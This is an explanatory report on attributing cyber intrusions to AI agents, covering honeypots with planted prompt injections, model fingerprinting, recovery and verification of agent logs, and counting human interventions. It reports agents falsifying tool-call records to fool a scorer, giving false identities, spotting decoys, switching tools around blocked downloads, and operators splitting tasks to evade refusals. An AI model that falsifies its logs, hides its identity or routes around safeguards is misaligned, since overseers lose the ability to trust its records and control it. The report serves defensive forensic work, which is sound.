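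The study also assumed that the visitor was an agent, which an intrusion investigator has to establish. *FP-Agent* (Wang, Shafiq and Vekaria, 2026) included human users as well as seven browsing agents, and showed that they could be distinguished by how they typed, scrolled and moved the mouse. But these habits are visible only on a web page built to record them, and an intruder who sends commands to a server leaves no mouse movements.

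Code the intruder uploaded may provide more evidence. Ghaleb (2026), in *Fingerprinting AI Coding Agents on GitHub*, distinguished five coding agents in 33,580 pull requests (proposed changes to software projects) by their commit messages and features of their code. A similar method might identify the tool that wrote an intruder's script, but it couldn't show who ran the script.

### When the agent belongs to the victim

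Commands that look like an AI intruder's may come from a coding agent used by the victim's own staff. Sophos' *When AI agents look like attackers* examines a week of Windows telemetry from June 2026, in which agents such as Claude Code, Cursor and Codex set off rules meant for attackers. By number of machines, rules against credential theft accounted for 56.2 per cent of the blocked activity, and rules against suspicious execution for 28.8 per cent. Sophos gives shares without totals, so the figures don't show how often agents set off these rules. It says that agents haven't yet caused a large shift in its detections.

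One agent decrypted saved browser credentials to automate a browser session, as a password thief would. In another case, Codex tried to download an ordinary Python installer with a built-in Windows tool that attackers often misuse. When a rule blocked the download, Codex tried several variations and then switched to a second such tool. Sophos says this kind of switch distinguishes a live attacker from a simple script, but that harmless agents now do it routinely.

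Before concluding that an intruder is an AI, investigators should list the agents that staff run on the affected machines, find out what tasks those agents had, and trace which program started each suspicious command. Otherwise they could attribute commands from an employee's agent to a human intruder and wrongly report that an AI ran the attack.

### What the standard catalogue records

The ATT&CK catalogue doesn't record who made the decisions. Its entry for logging in to another machine remotely is the same whether a person, a script or a model picked the machine. *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) studied 832 accounts that Anthropic banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. All 13,873 recorded actions fitted the catalogue, but it had no entry for a model deciding its next move during an attack, or for one carrying out the stages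 without human intervention.

Anthropic gave GTG-1002, the group behind the September 2025 campaign, the maximum risk score of 100. The group used 30 techniques, about as many as dozens of medium-risk accounts and fewer than several low-risk ones. It stood out because it used an agent to chain the techniques together, which a victim could not tell from a list of the techniques. Guru and colleagues want to add categories for autonomous behaviour to the catalogue of techniques. Investigators could then record that an intrusion was autonomous, but they would still need evidence to reach that conclusion.

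### Commands that a person pasted

The main limit of content evidence is that people can run what a model writes. If an intruder describes an error to a chatbot and pastes the answer into a terminal, the model's comments, made-up details and fixes end up on the victim's machine, even though a human chose to run every command.

The banned accounts suggest that this gap between writing and running is common. Of the 832, Guru and colleagues found 560 that used Claude to develop malware and only 54 that used it to move between machines inside a network. The sample isn't neutral, since Anthropic chose accounts it had caught and could describe in detail, and 80 per cent of them used Claude Code, which can run commands itself. Even so, a script that an AI evidently wrote is weak evidence that an AI chose the steps inside the network. This may change quickly, as the share of accounts that Anthropic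 rated medium risk or higher rose from 33 to 56 per cent between the two halves of the year, and Anthropic saw more accounts asking for help with live operations.

A person relaying commands from a chatbot needs time to copy the machine's response, wait for the model and paste the answer back. If dozens of commands each depend on the previous result and follow it within a few seconds, in several sessions at once, it is very unlikely that someone relayed them by hand. A slower or shorter sequence could have been relayed by hand or run by an AI directly. In the AWS intrusion, eight minutes was long enough for a practised person to relay several answers from a chatbot, and nothing in the code rules that out.

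## Using decoys to make an AI attacker reveal itself

Investigators who read logs after an intrusion are limited to what the intruder happened to do. They can't examine how the intruder fixed a failed command if none failed, or read code comments if the intruder uploaded no code. A defender who controls the target can create situations that draw out revealing behavior, usually with a honeypot, a decoy system that attracts intruders and records what they do.

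### What a decoy adds to the logs

Mittelsteadt and colleagues trace honeypots to 1986, when Clifford Stoll planted bait at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory to track a West German hacker. A decoy can be as small as a fake password in a file or as large as a working server. Nobody has a legitimate reason to use one, so almost any contact is suspicious, though an employee's coding agent could access one by accident. But humans, scripts and AI agents all set off the same alarm, so telling them apart takes a further test.

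Defenders can use a decoy to test an intruder because they control what the intruder sees. They can make a command fail and watch the response, or plant text that an intruder would react to only after reading it. They also know exactly when the intruder received the error or the text, so they can measure how long the intruder takes to react.

AWS described a recent case at its conference in December 2026. One of its decoys imitated a server for the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard for connecting language models to outside tools, and offered cloud credentials as bait. According to 林 (2026), in *AWS誘捕系統實測 AI Agent不到13分鐘狂飆94項入侵指令*, an AI agent carried out 94 actions there in 12.7 minutes. It tried five ways of moving test data and switched as soon as one failed.

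The average of one action every eight seconds doesn't rule out a person. The agent reportedly read the descriptions of the decoy's tools in 348 milliseconds, which no person could do, but this figure may not measure a model's reading, because programs that connect to such servers often fetch the list of tools automatically. The five methods are better evidence of an AI, especially if each new attempt responded to how the last one had failed. AWS can check this because it controlled the failures.

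A decoy helps only if it is in place before the attack and the intruder touches it. The same intruder may have hit another organisation's decoy, since AWS alone runs tens of thousands of sensors. Investigators would then have to show, from shared addresses or tools, that the same agent carried out both intrusions.

### Palisade's hidden instructions

Reworr and Dmitrii Volkov of Palisade Research, which studies AI's hacking abilities, built one of the first honeypots for catching AI agents. In *LLM Agent Honeypot*, they describe adapting Cowrie, an open-source decoy that imitates a server with remote login. They ran it on ten internet addresses in various countries, gave it sensitive-sounding domain names and listed it in search engines that hackers use.

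They then planted prompt injections in the login message, the output of common commands and some files. These are instructions placed where a language model will read them, in the hope that it will obey. One asked for the name of the first US president, which a language model can answer but an ordinary script cannot.

A person could also follow the planted instructions, so Reworr and Volkov added a timing test. In their laboratory, agents built on OpenAI's GPT-4o typically replied within 1.7 seconds, while human testers took several seconds. Most ordinary bots also reacted within 1.7 seconds, so speed alone couldn't identify an AI. Reworr and Volkov classified a visitor that followed the instructions as a potential AI agent, and as a confirmed one if it also did so quickly.

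In about three months, the honeypot recorded 8,130,731 interactions and eight potential agents. *Hunting for AI Hackers LLM Agent Honeypot*, a post by one of the honeypot's builders from slightly earlier in the trial, reports that only one of the eight had also passed the timing test. That one passed narrowly, with an average response time of 1.6 seconds. According to the post, agents often reply in under about 1.5 seconds.

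The slow session looked human, with gaps often over ten seconds, but it had also followed the planted instructions. Reworr and Volkov thought a person had probably played along, but a slow agent has since become more plausible. A 1.7-second limit would have classed even the JADEPUFFER intruder as human.

By December 2025 the *LLM Agent Honeypot* dashboard showed 16,629,593 interactions, 14 potential agents and three confirmed ones. The 14 potential agents came from only seven addresses, two of them nearly identical, so there may have been fewer than seven attackers. Mittelsteadt and colleagues give a count from early 2026 of more than 21 million attempts, with the same numbers of potential and confirmed agents.

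More than four million further attempts had therefore produced no new detection. Perhaps AI agents seldom attack cheap servers with weak passwords, but newer models may also have stopped following the planted instructions. Pasquini and colleagues planted a similar instruction, asking agents to identify themselves, in 30 test runs with five recent models. No agent gave its real name, and every one recognised the text as a prompt injection during the attack. The agents did send 27 messages to the address in the planted text, so such a trap could still show that a language model was reading it. But the text also exposed the decoy. In 12 of the 21 runs where the laboratory's naming hadn't already exposed it, the agent went on to call the machine a honeypot or trap.

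### One false alarm in a million

Eight detections among eight million interactions mean little without the detector's false alarm rate. Suppose that no AI agent ever visited, and that the detector wrongly flagged one interaction in a million. The expected number of false detections would be:

8,130,731 × 0.000001 ≈ 8.1

The honeypot would then record eight or more "agents" slightly more than half the time. If the rate were one in ten million, the expected number would be 0.8, and most of the eight would probably be real. Reworr and Volkov hadn't measured the rate, and they list testing the detector's accuracy as future work.

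Such a test would have to be very large. If a detector raises no false alarms in *n* trials on visitors known not to be AI, its true false-alarm rate could still be as high as about 3/*n* (at 95 per cent confidence). Showing that the rate is below one in a million would therefore take about three million trials without a false alarm.

A script would almost never name a US president by accident, so most false alarms would come from people. Someone at a keyboard might notice the strange message and play along, and eight such people would account for all eight detections in the three months. The timing test is meant to exclude people, and it left only one detection.

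The calculation also treats each interaction as a separate chance of a false alarm, but a script guessing passwords can generate thousands of interactions in one visit. The busiest address on the dashboard made 156,368 attempts. The relevant number is how many separate visitors saw the planted text and could have answered it. If there was one such visitor for every hundred interactions, there were about 81,000, and eight false detections would require an error rate of about one in 10,000 visitors. At one in a million, there would almost certainly have been none.

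For the same reason, the post's estimate that AI accounts for about 0.0001 per cent of attacks is a share of interactions, not of attackers. An agent that logs in once and works quietly adds far less to that total than a script that tries 100,000 passwords.

The false alarm rate matters more as traffic grows. Triggers of AWS's decoys for attacks on AI software rose from about 689,000 to 6.2 million between the first and third quarters of 2026, 林 reports. At the higher figure, one false alarm per million triggers would add about six false detections.

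### How Shibboleth gets an agent to identify itself

Pasquini and colleagues built Shibboleth to find out which model and harness are behind an attack. It takes its name from the biblical password whose pronunciation betrayed outsiders. A Shibboleth decoy doesn't address the model with planted instructions. It makes the identifying information part of what a visitor has to supply to get the bait. In the main example, an MCP server, this happens in stages:

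1. The server offers access keys and passwords for a set of substations.
2. To open a session, the visitor has to declare which model it is using. The server rejects badly formed names, placeholders and the names of retired models, which agents often send first.
3. The visitor then has to write several short documents, such as a log entry, a risk assessment and a note on how to undo the change. The server releases the keys after it accepts the last one.
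4. Afterwards, a classifier compares the writing with samples from known models.
5. The final answer is the first valid name the visitor declared. If it declared none, the classifier's answer is used instead.

The filtering in the second stage matters because agents often try several names. In the tests, 32 per cent of runs included at least one false name. An investigator who accepted the first name offered would have been right in 76 per cent of runs, compared with 89 per cent for one who accepted the first valid name.

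The classifier is simple. It splits each text into short runs of two to five characters, counts them and gives more weight to the rarer ones, which turns the text into a long list of numbers, or vector. It averages the vectors of everything the visitor wrote into a fingerprint *f*. Each known model *m* has a template *T<sub>m</sub>*, made in the same way from sample attacks, and *μ* is the average of all the samples. The classifier picks the model with the highest value of:

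cos(*f* − *μ*, *T<sub>m</sub>* − *μ*)

This cosine is larger when the two vectors point in more similar directions. Subtracting *μ* removes what the samples have in common, such as phrases that any model would use in a log entry, and leaves the differences in style.

A separate decoy poses as a controller for a fleet of machines and tests for the harness defaults described earlier. It leaks three credentials, each in a format that a different set of harnesses hides. It also holds one request open for 150 seconds and records whether several checks arrive together. Each observation rules out some harnesses. If one observation leaves only A and B, and another leaves only B and C, the harness must be B.

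### How accurate it was

The main tests covered 15 models and seven kinds of task, from finding weaknesses to stealing data. Most models ran in three different harnesses. Pasquini and colleagues included few of the most capable proprietary models, because those often refuse to carry out attacks. In a smaller test, they told six of the models to hide their identity and give a particular false name.

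| Test | Declared name correct | Writing classifier correct | Combined answer correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| MCP server, 15 models | 88% | 45% | 91% |
| Service for messages between agents, 15 models | 90% | 54% | 92% |
| Same messaging service, six models, no instruction to hide | 95% | 81% | 100% |
| Same messaging service, six models told to give a false name | 8% | 77% | 8% |

Shibboleth's accuracy of about 90 per cent therefore comes mostly from agents that give their real name when a service requires one. On its own, the classifier is right about half the time, compared with about 7 per cent for guessing. Its accuracy on the MCP server fell to 36 per cent for kinds of task missing from its training data. The combined accuracy of the classifier and declared names barely changed in that test, because a declared name doesn't depend on training.

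The agents told to hide their identity gave the false name in 92 per cent of runs. The combined answer then failed almost completely, because it accepts any valid name. Pasquini and colleagues propose trusting a name only if they have a writing template for that model, which raises the score to 79 per cent. But they had chosen false names without templates, so they didn't test the revised rule on an agent that falsely claims to be a model with a template. The rule would presumably accept that claim.

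The classifier's 77 per cent is encouraging but probably optimistic. It had scored 81 per cent on the same six models before anyone told them to hide, but only 54 per cent on all 15, so the six were an easier test than the full set. The instruction also covered only the agents' names, not their writing style.

In the harness test, Pasquini and colleagues correctly identified which of four harnesses was in use in 92 per cent of runs. About half of the correct answers relied on clues that the model could have produced by itself, for example by choosing to send its requests one at a time. Claude Opus 5 was the only model that ran in Claude Code, so some of the apparent differences between harnesses may be differences between models. The strongest clues were never wrong, but some sessions of only four to six requests yielded no usable clues.

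The tests included no human visitors or ordinary scripts. A script would probably fail to write the required documents, but a person could write them, or have a chatbot do it, and claim to be any model. Like *Trace*, the writing classifier always picks a known model. The 90 per cent figure is therefore the chance that it names the right model when the visitor is an AI agent. The tests did not measure a false positive rate for humans.

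A small deployment on the internet has recorded real attacks. In one, the decoy identified the model as DeepSeek-V4.1 running in DeepSeek Harness, neither of which had been in the tests. A declaration can reveal a model that investigators have never studied, but in a real attack they have no known answer to check it against.

### Agents that recognise decoys

These techniques depend on the agent mistaking the decoy for a real system. *Rouxii* (Cordeiro, Mongardini and Vasilomanolakis, 2026) tested AI attackers on networks that contained common open-source honeypots. With ordinary instructions, the agents identified 19 per cent of the decoys. When the instructions also explained the known signs of a decoy, they identified 97 per cent and mistook the real service for a decoy only 0.7 per cent of the time. The signs turned up about equally often in both groups, so the agents with ordinary instructions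 had the evidence but didn't interpret it as deception.

*Honeyval* (Vero, Kaczmarczyck and colleagues, 2026) tested honeypots in which a language model writes the replies. Attacking agents could report a decoy and leave, but in most set-ups they did so well under 40 per cent of the time. They also sent these decoys an average of 78.5 requests, compared with 30.7 for decoys with fixed rules, which gives investigators more to analyse. The agents had no list of signs to look for, so the result doesn't show how these decoys would fare against agents prepared like those in *Rouxii*.

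*LLM-Based Penetration Testing in the Presence of Honeypots* (Xie, Nagasubramaniam and colleagues, 2026) describes a test in which an agent had tools for spotting decoys among 20 machines, eight of them honeypots. Before the agent broke in, the tools caught half of the honeypots and rejected no real machines. After it broke in, they caught all of the honeypots. This perfect score is limited evidence of the tools' ability, because the researchers had configured the honeypots and the real machines to differ in a way that the tool used after the break-in checked.

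Many AI agents still touch decoys. Tracebit's *ARTEX keeps changing. It still hits canaries* reports that an attack agent called ARTEX touched a planted decoy in all 59 test runs, usually within five minutes. Tracebit sells decoys, so it has an interest in this result. A single touch is enough to raise an alarm. Mittelsteadt and colleagues cite a study in which all 120 professional human testers also interacted with decoys, even when warned.

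Decoys will tend to catch agents whose operators took no precautions. A honeypot that detects no AI agents is therefore weak evidence that none are present. An agent that recognises a decoy may also stay and leave misleading traces, so investigators should check its activity there against evidence from real systems.

### What a model's name leaves open

Even if Shibboleth correctly identifies both the model and the harness, investigators still don't know whether a human approved each step. The same model in the same harness would write the same kind of log entry and handle the leaked credentials in the same way whether or not a person was confirming every command. For example, in the reports on the AWS decoy, 林 describes the agent's actions as autonomous, whereas Boero (2026), in *Un agent IA a tenté de pirater un faux serveur d'AWS*, says that it acted almost without human help. "Almost"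 could mean anything from one instruction at the start to an approval at every important step.

Mittelsteadt and colleagues suggest looking for pauses at decision points, which may mean that a person is reviewing the agent's work. A decoy could provide a fairer test of this than ordinary logs. The defender could offer two steps that are equally hard for a model, but make one of them something only a cautious operator would want to approve first, such as copying out a large database. A longer delay before that step, repeated across several visits, would suggest human review. The absence of a delay would be weaker evidence against review, because the operator may have approved such steps in advance.

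The agent's instructions would be more informative, since they could show what a human had asked it to do. Reworr and Volkov tried and failed to extract them from the visitor in their fastest session. Even in their laboratory, agents were less likely to reveal their instructions than to follow a planted command.

Mittelsteadt and colleagues also propose decoys for agents that have escaped human control. Such an agent would need computing power, money and credentials to keep going, so a defender could plant fake versions of these. But criminals and the agents working for them seek the same things. Mittelsteadt and colleagues say that distinguishing highly autonomous agents under human control from those outside it is an unsolved problem.

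A correct model name is still a useful lead. If the model runs only on its developer's service, investigators know which company to ask for the agent log.

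## Obtaining the agent's logs and checking that they are complete

A victim's systems record what an intruder did there. The agent's log also records what led to each step, including any order a human gave, so it is much better evidence of who was in charge. Investigators can get the log from the model's provider, the operator's server or someone else's machine the operator was using. Any of these may hold only part of the log, and in the Hugging Face case the agents had altered some of the records.

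### What the log contains

A full log starts with the standing instructions that the operator and the harness gave the model. It then records the messages sent to the model, its reasoning (if it was kept), its tool calls and their results, usually with timestamps. The provider also has account data, such as an email address, payment details and the IP addresses the customer connected from.

Suppose an intruder copied a customer database at 03:10. The command looks the same on the victim's machine whether a human or the model chose that database, but the agent log may show which one did. The entry before the command might be a human message asking for that database, or a list of twenty databases from which the model picked one unprompted.

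Instructions in a log can come from a human, from automatic messages that the harness adds, or from other agents. Greenblatt and two colleagues from METR write that the Hugging Face agents received requests and assignments from other agents and may have taken these for instructions. Investigators therefore have to find out where each instruction came from before they treat it as a sign of human direction.

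The model's reasoning can show what it noticed and planned, but models' stated reasons sometimes have little to do with their choices. The order of messages, tool calls and results is more reliable evidence.

### Asking the provider

An operator can wipe their own server but normally can't alter or delete the provider's records. The victim usually can't force the provider to hand over those records, so either the provider has to volunteer them or the police have to get a court order. If the provider is abroad, the police also need help from the authorities there.

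Meanwhile, the provider may be deleting records. Under terms published in 2025, OpenAI normally kept API prompts and replies for up to 30 days, and Google kept those sent through the Gemini API for 55 days. Anthropic kept them for up to 30 days, or up to two years if its safety systems had flagged the conversation. Some business customers could arrange for the provider to keep nothing, and ordinary chat accounts had different rules. Investigators should check the current terms, since providers change them, and should ask the provider to preserve the records even if they don't yet have legal authority to read them.

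These limits matter little if the victim discovers the intrusion within days, as most of the victims in Sophos' cases did. But if the intruders stay for nearly 400 days, like those Kutscher mentions, the provider may have only the last month of conversation, which would not include the instruction that started the operation.

A longer retention limit for flagged conversations helps only if the safety systems flag the right ones. Help Net Security's *Low-skilled attacker used Claude, Codex to breach 14 companies* describes a case with more than 1,000 agent sessions, in which Claude raised nine policy violations and OpenAI's Codex raised one. The providers may have flagged more without telling the user, but based on those numbers, most of the evidence would have been kept only for the shorter period.

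A provider can also hold a complete log without noticing what is in it. On 18 July 2026, Claude Haiku 4.5 sent a false tip to a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders. The model was working for Anthropic itself, and its assignment was to make up example tasks for randomly selected webpages and carry them out, according to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026). CBS News' *Philadelphia police says its unsolved murder website received "false homicide tip"* (2026) reports that Anthropic did not notify the police until 7 October, 81 days later. The company may have found the tip somewhat earlier, during a review of what Claude had done on real websites in evaluations and internal use. If a customer's agent had sent the tip and no safety system had flagged it, a provider with a 30-day or 55-day retention limit could have deleted the log before anyone thought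 to look.

The volume of logs makes this kind of delay likely. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* describes a search for models that had reached the open internet during evaluations. At one minute per transcript, a person working without sleep would need about 915 years, so software has to do the searching, and it may miss behaviour that nobody thought to specify.

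In the transcripts from that search, Anthropic had also told Claude that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected it to the real internet. Someone reading only the transcripts could mistake an attack on a real company for an exercise, while network records would have shown that the traffic reached the internet.

### A server that the attacker exposed

Investigators sometimes get the operator's own copy of the agent's logs because the operator makes a mistake. Unit 42, Palo Alto Networks' threat research team, found such a copy belonging to a Chinese-speaking operator who controlled an agent through Telegram. In response to one command, the agent started a file server in the operator's home directory and exposed everything there, including configuration files, API keys, target lists, command history and session logs.

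Unit 42 identified the model as DeepSeek and the harness as Hermes Agent from the session logs and configuration files, so it didn't have to infer them from writing style or hidden passwords, as Shibboleth does. Andy Piazza, Unit 42's research director, said in IT Brew's *Unit 42 uncovers AI-enabled autonomous hacking campaign* that his team could also read the instructions the operator was giving the models.

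Investigators can learn much more from an agent's log than from a target's records, as one session from 7 May 2026 shows. The agent began with a known flaw in Langflow, the tool for building AI workflows. It found 84 Langflow servers, one of them running a vulnerable version, but the attack failed because that server lacked a setting the exploit needed. The agent wrote that there were few installations and that it should look for a more widespread flaw. It then compared ten product families and chose n8n, another automation tool, with 25,209 installations in China. It sampled about 100 of them, probed about 40 and found three running vulnerable versions. One of the three required a login for the forms the agent needed. The agent then scanned more than 50 others without finding a way in, and the recovered data ends there.

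Each of those 40 organisations would have seen one or two requests for its software version. None of them could have learned that the agent had abandoned one product and picked another, which is the best evidence in the case that the AI was choosing the steps.

Unit 42 recovered no operator input after the first task, but it can't show that there was none. Its description of these attacks as running without human intervention is therefore slightly stronger than the files support. The operator certainly sent commands at some point, since one of them led to the exposed file server.

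The log is also least complete for the attacks that worked. Both of the agent's attempts failed, whereas the operator stole data from three organisations and ran commands on 11 Marimo notebooks in campaigns that Unit 42 classes as manual. The operator had given Codex full access to the directories where they developed exploits, and Unit 42 considers it notable that these directories match the successful campaigns. But the operator had limited Codex's local storage and no Codex conversations survived on the server, so Unit 42 can't verify whether a model helped with the "manual" attacks.

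OpenAI might be able to, because the local setting did not affect its own safety records. It told Unit 42 that its safeguards had refused some requests and that it had already disabled an account it believes was linked to the campaign. When investigators find an operator's files, they should still ask every provider named in them for its copy of the logs.

### Logs left on someone else's machine

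The attacker in the Help Net Security case ran Claude Code and Codex on someone else's server. The server's owner discovered the break-in, downloaded the attacker's entire working directory and gave it to OALABS, a security research group. Because the agents had run on that server, the directory held the full session logs, with the attacker's prompts, the tools the models used and the models' reasoning.

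The logs leave little doubt about what the attacker did and what Claude did. The attacker typed vague orders such as "recon this", and Claude researched the exposed services, wrote exploits, tested access and collected data. At least 14 companies were victims. The logs also helped OALABS identify the attacker, who had asked Claude to improve a CV with his full name on it and later confirmed his home internet address.

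Cisco Talos' *Keep going bro, you've got this* notes that Claude Code, Codex, Cursor and Gemini leave prompt logs on the machines where people run them. But in one credential-theft case, Talos recovered no conversation, only the instructions the operator had written for the AI, the tools it had built, their output, and a file listing 121 kinds of command that the AI could run without asking. Those files show that a human set the goal and approved many steps in advance, but not whether the human gave further orders once the work began.

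A defender can also obtain part of a log by impersonating the model's host. Some attackers look for AI services left open to the internet and use them without paying, a practice called LLMjacking. *Symantec Uncovers AI Agent Hijacking Models for Autonomous Attacks* (Poireault, 2026) describes a honeypot that posed as such a service. In summer 2026, the honeypot captured the full instructions of an agent designed to take up to 100,000 actions without human approval, using about 74 tools for tasks such as scanning, stealing credentials and installing cryptocurrency miners.

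A language model doesn't remember earlier requests, so many harnesses resend the instructions each time, along with as much of the conversation as the model needs. Sysdig reconstructed the whole design of one attack tool because it sent its full instructions with every request. A single request from late in an operation can contain much of what came before, although some harnesses shorten or summarise older messages.

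Symantec's capture is strong evidence of what the operators wanted but much weaker evidence of what the agent could do alone, because the honeypot didn't execute the attacker's tools. The design limits the agent to 100,000 actions, and it may never have come near that number. A human could also have been watching from another window.

### Where the trail breaks

An AI service's logs can identify the wrong person when an attacker uses stolen access. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes suspected affiliates of ShinyHunters, a criminal group that steals data and demands payment not to publish it. They stole keys for AI services from several victims and used one for about three weeks to break into a French retail chain, probe an identity platform and continue an earlier attack on a nonprofit. The account data for all this work pointed to the key's legitimate owner.

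An attacker who uses a stolen key still sends prompts and tool calls to the provider, so the key hides the operator's identity but not how much the operator directed. However, the attacker's requests are hard to separate from the key owner's. A French-speaking hacktivist in the same Anthropic report ran a month-long campaign entirely on stolen keys and rotated them to blend in with the owners' traffic. Investigators would have to sort the requests by address, harness instructions and subject, and could easily miss some.

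Resold access can mislead investigators about which model an intruder used. One group that Anthropic tracked sold what it claimed was cheap access to Claude but secretly passed its customers' requests to a different model. If one of those customers used the service for an intrusion, the configuration files on their machine would list Claude, but Anthropic would have no record of the conversation, and the reseller might have the only copy outside the customer's machine.

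If an operator runs an open-weight model on their own hardware, no provider has a log, but operators don't always run it there. The operator in the Unit 42 case could have downloaded a DeepSeek model but used DeepSeek's online service. DeepSeek may therefore have a log, though foreign investigators may struggle to get it. Investigators are worse off when the operator hijacked someone else's model, because an owner who left it open to the internet by accident probably didn't keep careful records of what strangers asked it.

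Operators also divide their work. Cisco Talos found attackers splitting risky tasks across several sessions and files so that no single request looked alarming, and one attacker who switched to an uncensored model when the first model refused. Anthropic reported that another attacker stole keys for several providers from an AI vendor. To combine the records that each provider holds, investigators need reliable timestamps and a detail that appears in more than one provider's records, such as a target, file or stolen password.

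Human approvals may not be in any of these logs. Two people can discuss a target by phone or in a separate chat, and one of them can then start the agent with a single sentence. A human can also control the agent by editing files. A Russian espionage operator in Anthropic's report mostly stepped in to change the written workflows that the agents followed. Investigators should therefore collect old versions of the instruction files as well as chat messages, because the messages alone would lead them to underestimate that operator's part in the campaign.

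### When agents alter their own records

OpenAI gave Greenblatt and his colleagues about 1,300 transcripts from the period of the Hugging Face attack, including the agents' reasoning. These logs were far better than most investigators can expect. Yet in at least 96 of them, about 7 per cent, the agents had falsified tool calls, so those parts of the transcript didn't match what the agent had actually run or received.

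All the falsified entries that the investigators found were small, obvious tests. The agents were trying to fool an automated scorer that they expected to read their transcripts, and the investigators saw no sign of attempts to deceive people. The tests still matter, because an agent that can falsify a harmless result could probably do the same to an important one. The true share may be higher than 7 per cent, because an AI-assisted search for altered transcripts missed several known cases and the investigators couldn't rule out subtler changes. They looked for agents that had altered many entries to achieve a larger goal and found none.

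Investigators can't assume that an agent's log is accurate. A false result in the log could make a successful step look like a failure, or hide which command the agent ran. Before relying on an entry that would change their conclusion, investigators should try to confirm it with evidence that the agent couldn't have written.

### Finding out what is missing

Missing entries were more widespread than false ones. Most of the transcripts lacked a small part of the agent's activity, often because an environment reset had wiped the most recent entries. Some also seemed to end early.

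Greenblatt and his colleagues measured the gaps in the transcripts by checking them against a separate record, the message board the agents used to communicate. They picked 100 messages at random and searched the transcripts for the action that had written each one. They concluded that the agents in their set were responsible for well over 95 per cent of the relevant activity on the board, and that the transcripts contained a bit over 90 per cent of it once they allowed for the missing pieces.

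Other investigators could copy this test wherever a second record exists. Even if they traced all 100 sampled messages, up to about 3 per cent of the total could still be missing (at 95 per cent confidence). The test also can't detect an agent that never wrote to the board, or an order that a human gave elsewhere.

The search used to select logs also affects which agents appear in them. OpenAI first supplied about 285 transcripts, which it had found by searching for signs of the intrusion. Such a search is more likely to find agents that did something conspicuous. The investigators later received a broader, overlapping set of 1,196, which came from a simple search for contact with the message board. They couldn't query OpenAI's systems directly, so they depended on the company to run each search. OpenAI attested that the transcripts were unredacted, and the investigators saw no sign of redaction.

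The transcripts had approximate start and end times but no times for individual actions. The investigators had to reconstruct these, and checked their method against exact times that OpenAI retrieved for 20 tool calls. Approximate times are good enough to establish the order of events over several days, but may not be precise enough to measure whether an agent reacted in five seconds or fifteen.

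### What copies, signatures and matching can repair

A second copy of a log reveals later changes to the original, provided the copy was out of the intruder's reach before they could alter the log. OpenAI copied the message board on 20 July, but agents had gained administrator access to the system behind it by 19 July. Greenblatt and his colleagues think it unlikely that the agents changed the board in any important way, though they can't exclude it. With a copy from a few days earlier, they could have compared the two versions.

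Comparing the provider's logs with those on the operator's machine won't reveal a false entry that appears in both. The provider receives tool results only from the harness, so if an agent alters a result before the harness sends it, both sets of logs will contain the same false result.

Signed records protect against later changes in a different way. The logging software runs each entry through a hash function, which turns any text into a short code that changes if the text does. The code for entry *n* also depends on the code before it:

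*h<sub>n</sub>* = H(*h<sub>n−1</sub>*, *e<sub>n</sub>*)

Here *e<sub>n</sub>* is the new entry and H is the hash function. If someone edits or removes entry 50, the codes from that point on no longer match. Every minute or so, a separate machine signs the latest code with a secret key and stores it, so investigators can tell if an intruder recalculates the whole chain or cuts off its end.

A signature on a log entry proves that the entry hasn't changed since the machine signed it, but not that the entry was true or that the software recorded everything. If an agent can access the signing key, it can sign any entry, including false ones.

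Investigators should match the agent log against the victim's logs in both directions, which can expose entries that were false from the start. A command recorded on the victim's system but missing from the agent log means the log is incomplete or another intruder was present. A command in the agent log that left no trace on the victim's system may be false, or the connection may have failed, or the victim may have lost its records. If the agent controlled the victim's machine, it could have altered the logs there too, so records from a separate network monitor are safer.

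Matching can verify only the steps that reached the victim. In the Unit 42 session, the targets' logs could confirm the agent's scans and attempted attacks, but not why it switched from Langflow to n8n or whether a human had messaged it on Telegram.

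## Counting how often a human stepped in

An agent log may contain thousands of entries, and even when it is complete and accurate, two investigators can read the same entries and disagree about whether the human was directing the agent or only checking on it. Counting the human's interventions narrows the disagreement, as long as the investigators decide beforehand what to count.

### Coding the log

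SyFI TraceLab, a public collection of logs from ordinary use of Claude and Codex, has separate statistics for sessions, requests, agent steps and human waits. One session often includes several requests, so an investigator who mixes these units can make almost any operation look autonomous. A workable procedure is:

1. Choose the scope, preferably one operator's work against one target, from the first message that names the target to the last action against it.
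2. Set aside messages that no human wrote, such as the harness's automatic prompts, and messages from people who had no part in the intrusion.
3. Give each remaining message one or more of the six codes below.
4. For each stretch between human messages, record how long it lasted, how many tool calls the agent made, and any major step it took, such as entering a new machine or copying data out.
5. Note whether the agent changed course after each message.

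| Code | What the human does | Invented example |
|---|---|---|
| Target choice | Picks or rules out a victim, machine or set of data | "Leave the bank, do the insurer" |
| Instruction | Sets a goal or a method | "Find the customer records" |
| Approval | Allows or forbids a step the agent has proposed | "Go ahead" |
| Correction | Challenges a result or a plan | "That password is old, check again" |
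| Technical help | Supplies something the agent lacked | A working login, or a fix for a broken tool |
| Restart | Resumes stopped work without changing the goal | "Keep going" |

Technology Magazine (2026) quotes some of the messages that the operators sent in the GTG-1002 campaign, as described by Jacob Klein, Anthropic's head of threat intelligence. "Yes, continue" and "Don't continue" both count as approvals under this scheme, because in each case the human is ruling on a step that Claude proposed. "Are you sure?" is a correction. "Thank you for this information" fits none of the codes, so an investigator should keep it in the record but not count it.

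One "Don't continue" followed by a change of course is better evidence that a human was exercising control than fifty approvals in a row, each given within a few seconds. An operator who approves proposals that quickly could have stopped the agent but may not have read what it proposed.

Investigators should also separate working time from waiting time. If an agent asks for approval at six in the evening and the operator answers at nine the next morning, the 15 hours in between are neither autonomous work nor human review.

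Two people should code the log separately and compare results. The usual measure of agreement, Cohen's kappa, allows for matches that would happen by chance. If the coders agree on 85 per cent of messages and would agree on 40 per cent by chance, kappa is:

(0.85 − 0.40) / (1 − 0.40) = 0.75

A score of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. A low score means the definitions are too loose for the counts to be very useful.

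### What silence can mean

Suppose a log contains three hours of work and 200 tool calls without a single human message, and the investigators have ruled out missing entries. The operator may have gone to bed, watched every step and seen no reason to interfere, or given orders somewhere else. CloudSEK, a security company, describes an operator who ran several coding agents with every safety approval disabled but assigned their tasks and monitored them over Telegram. Someone who checked only the agents' approval records would conclude that nobody was supervising them.

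Approvals given in advance cause a similar problem. In the Cisco Talos case, the operator pre-approved 121 kinds of command in one decision, and the agent then had no reason to ask again. Investigators can code this as one approval and link it to every later action it covered.

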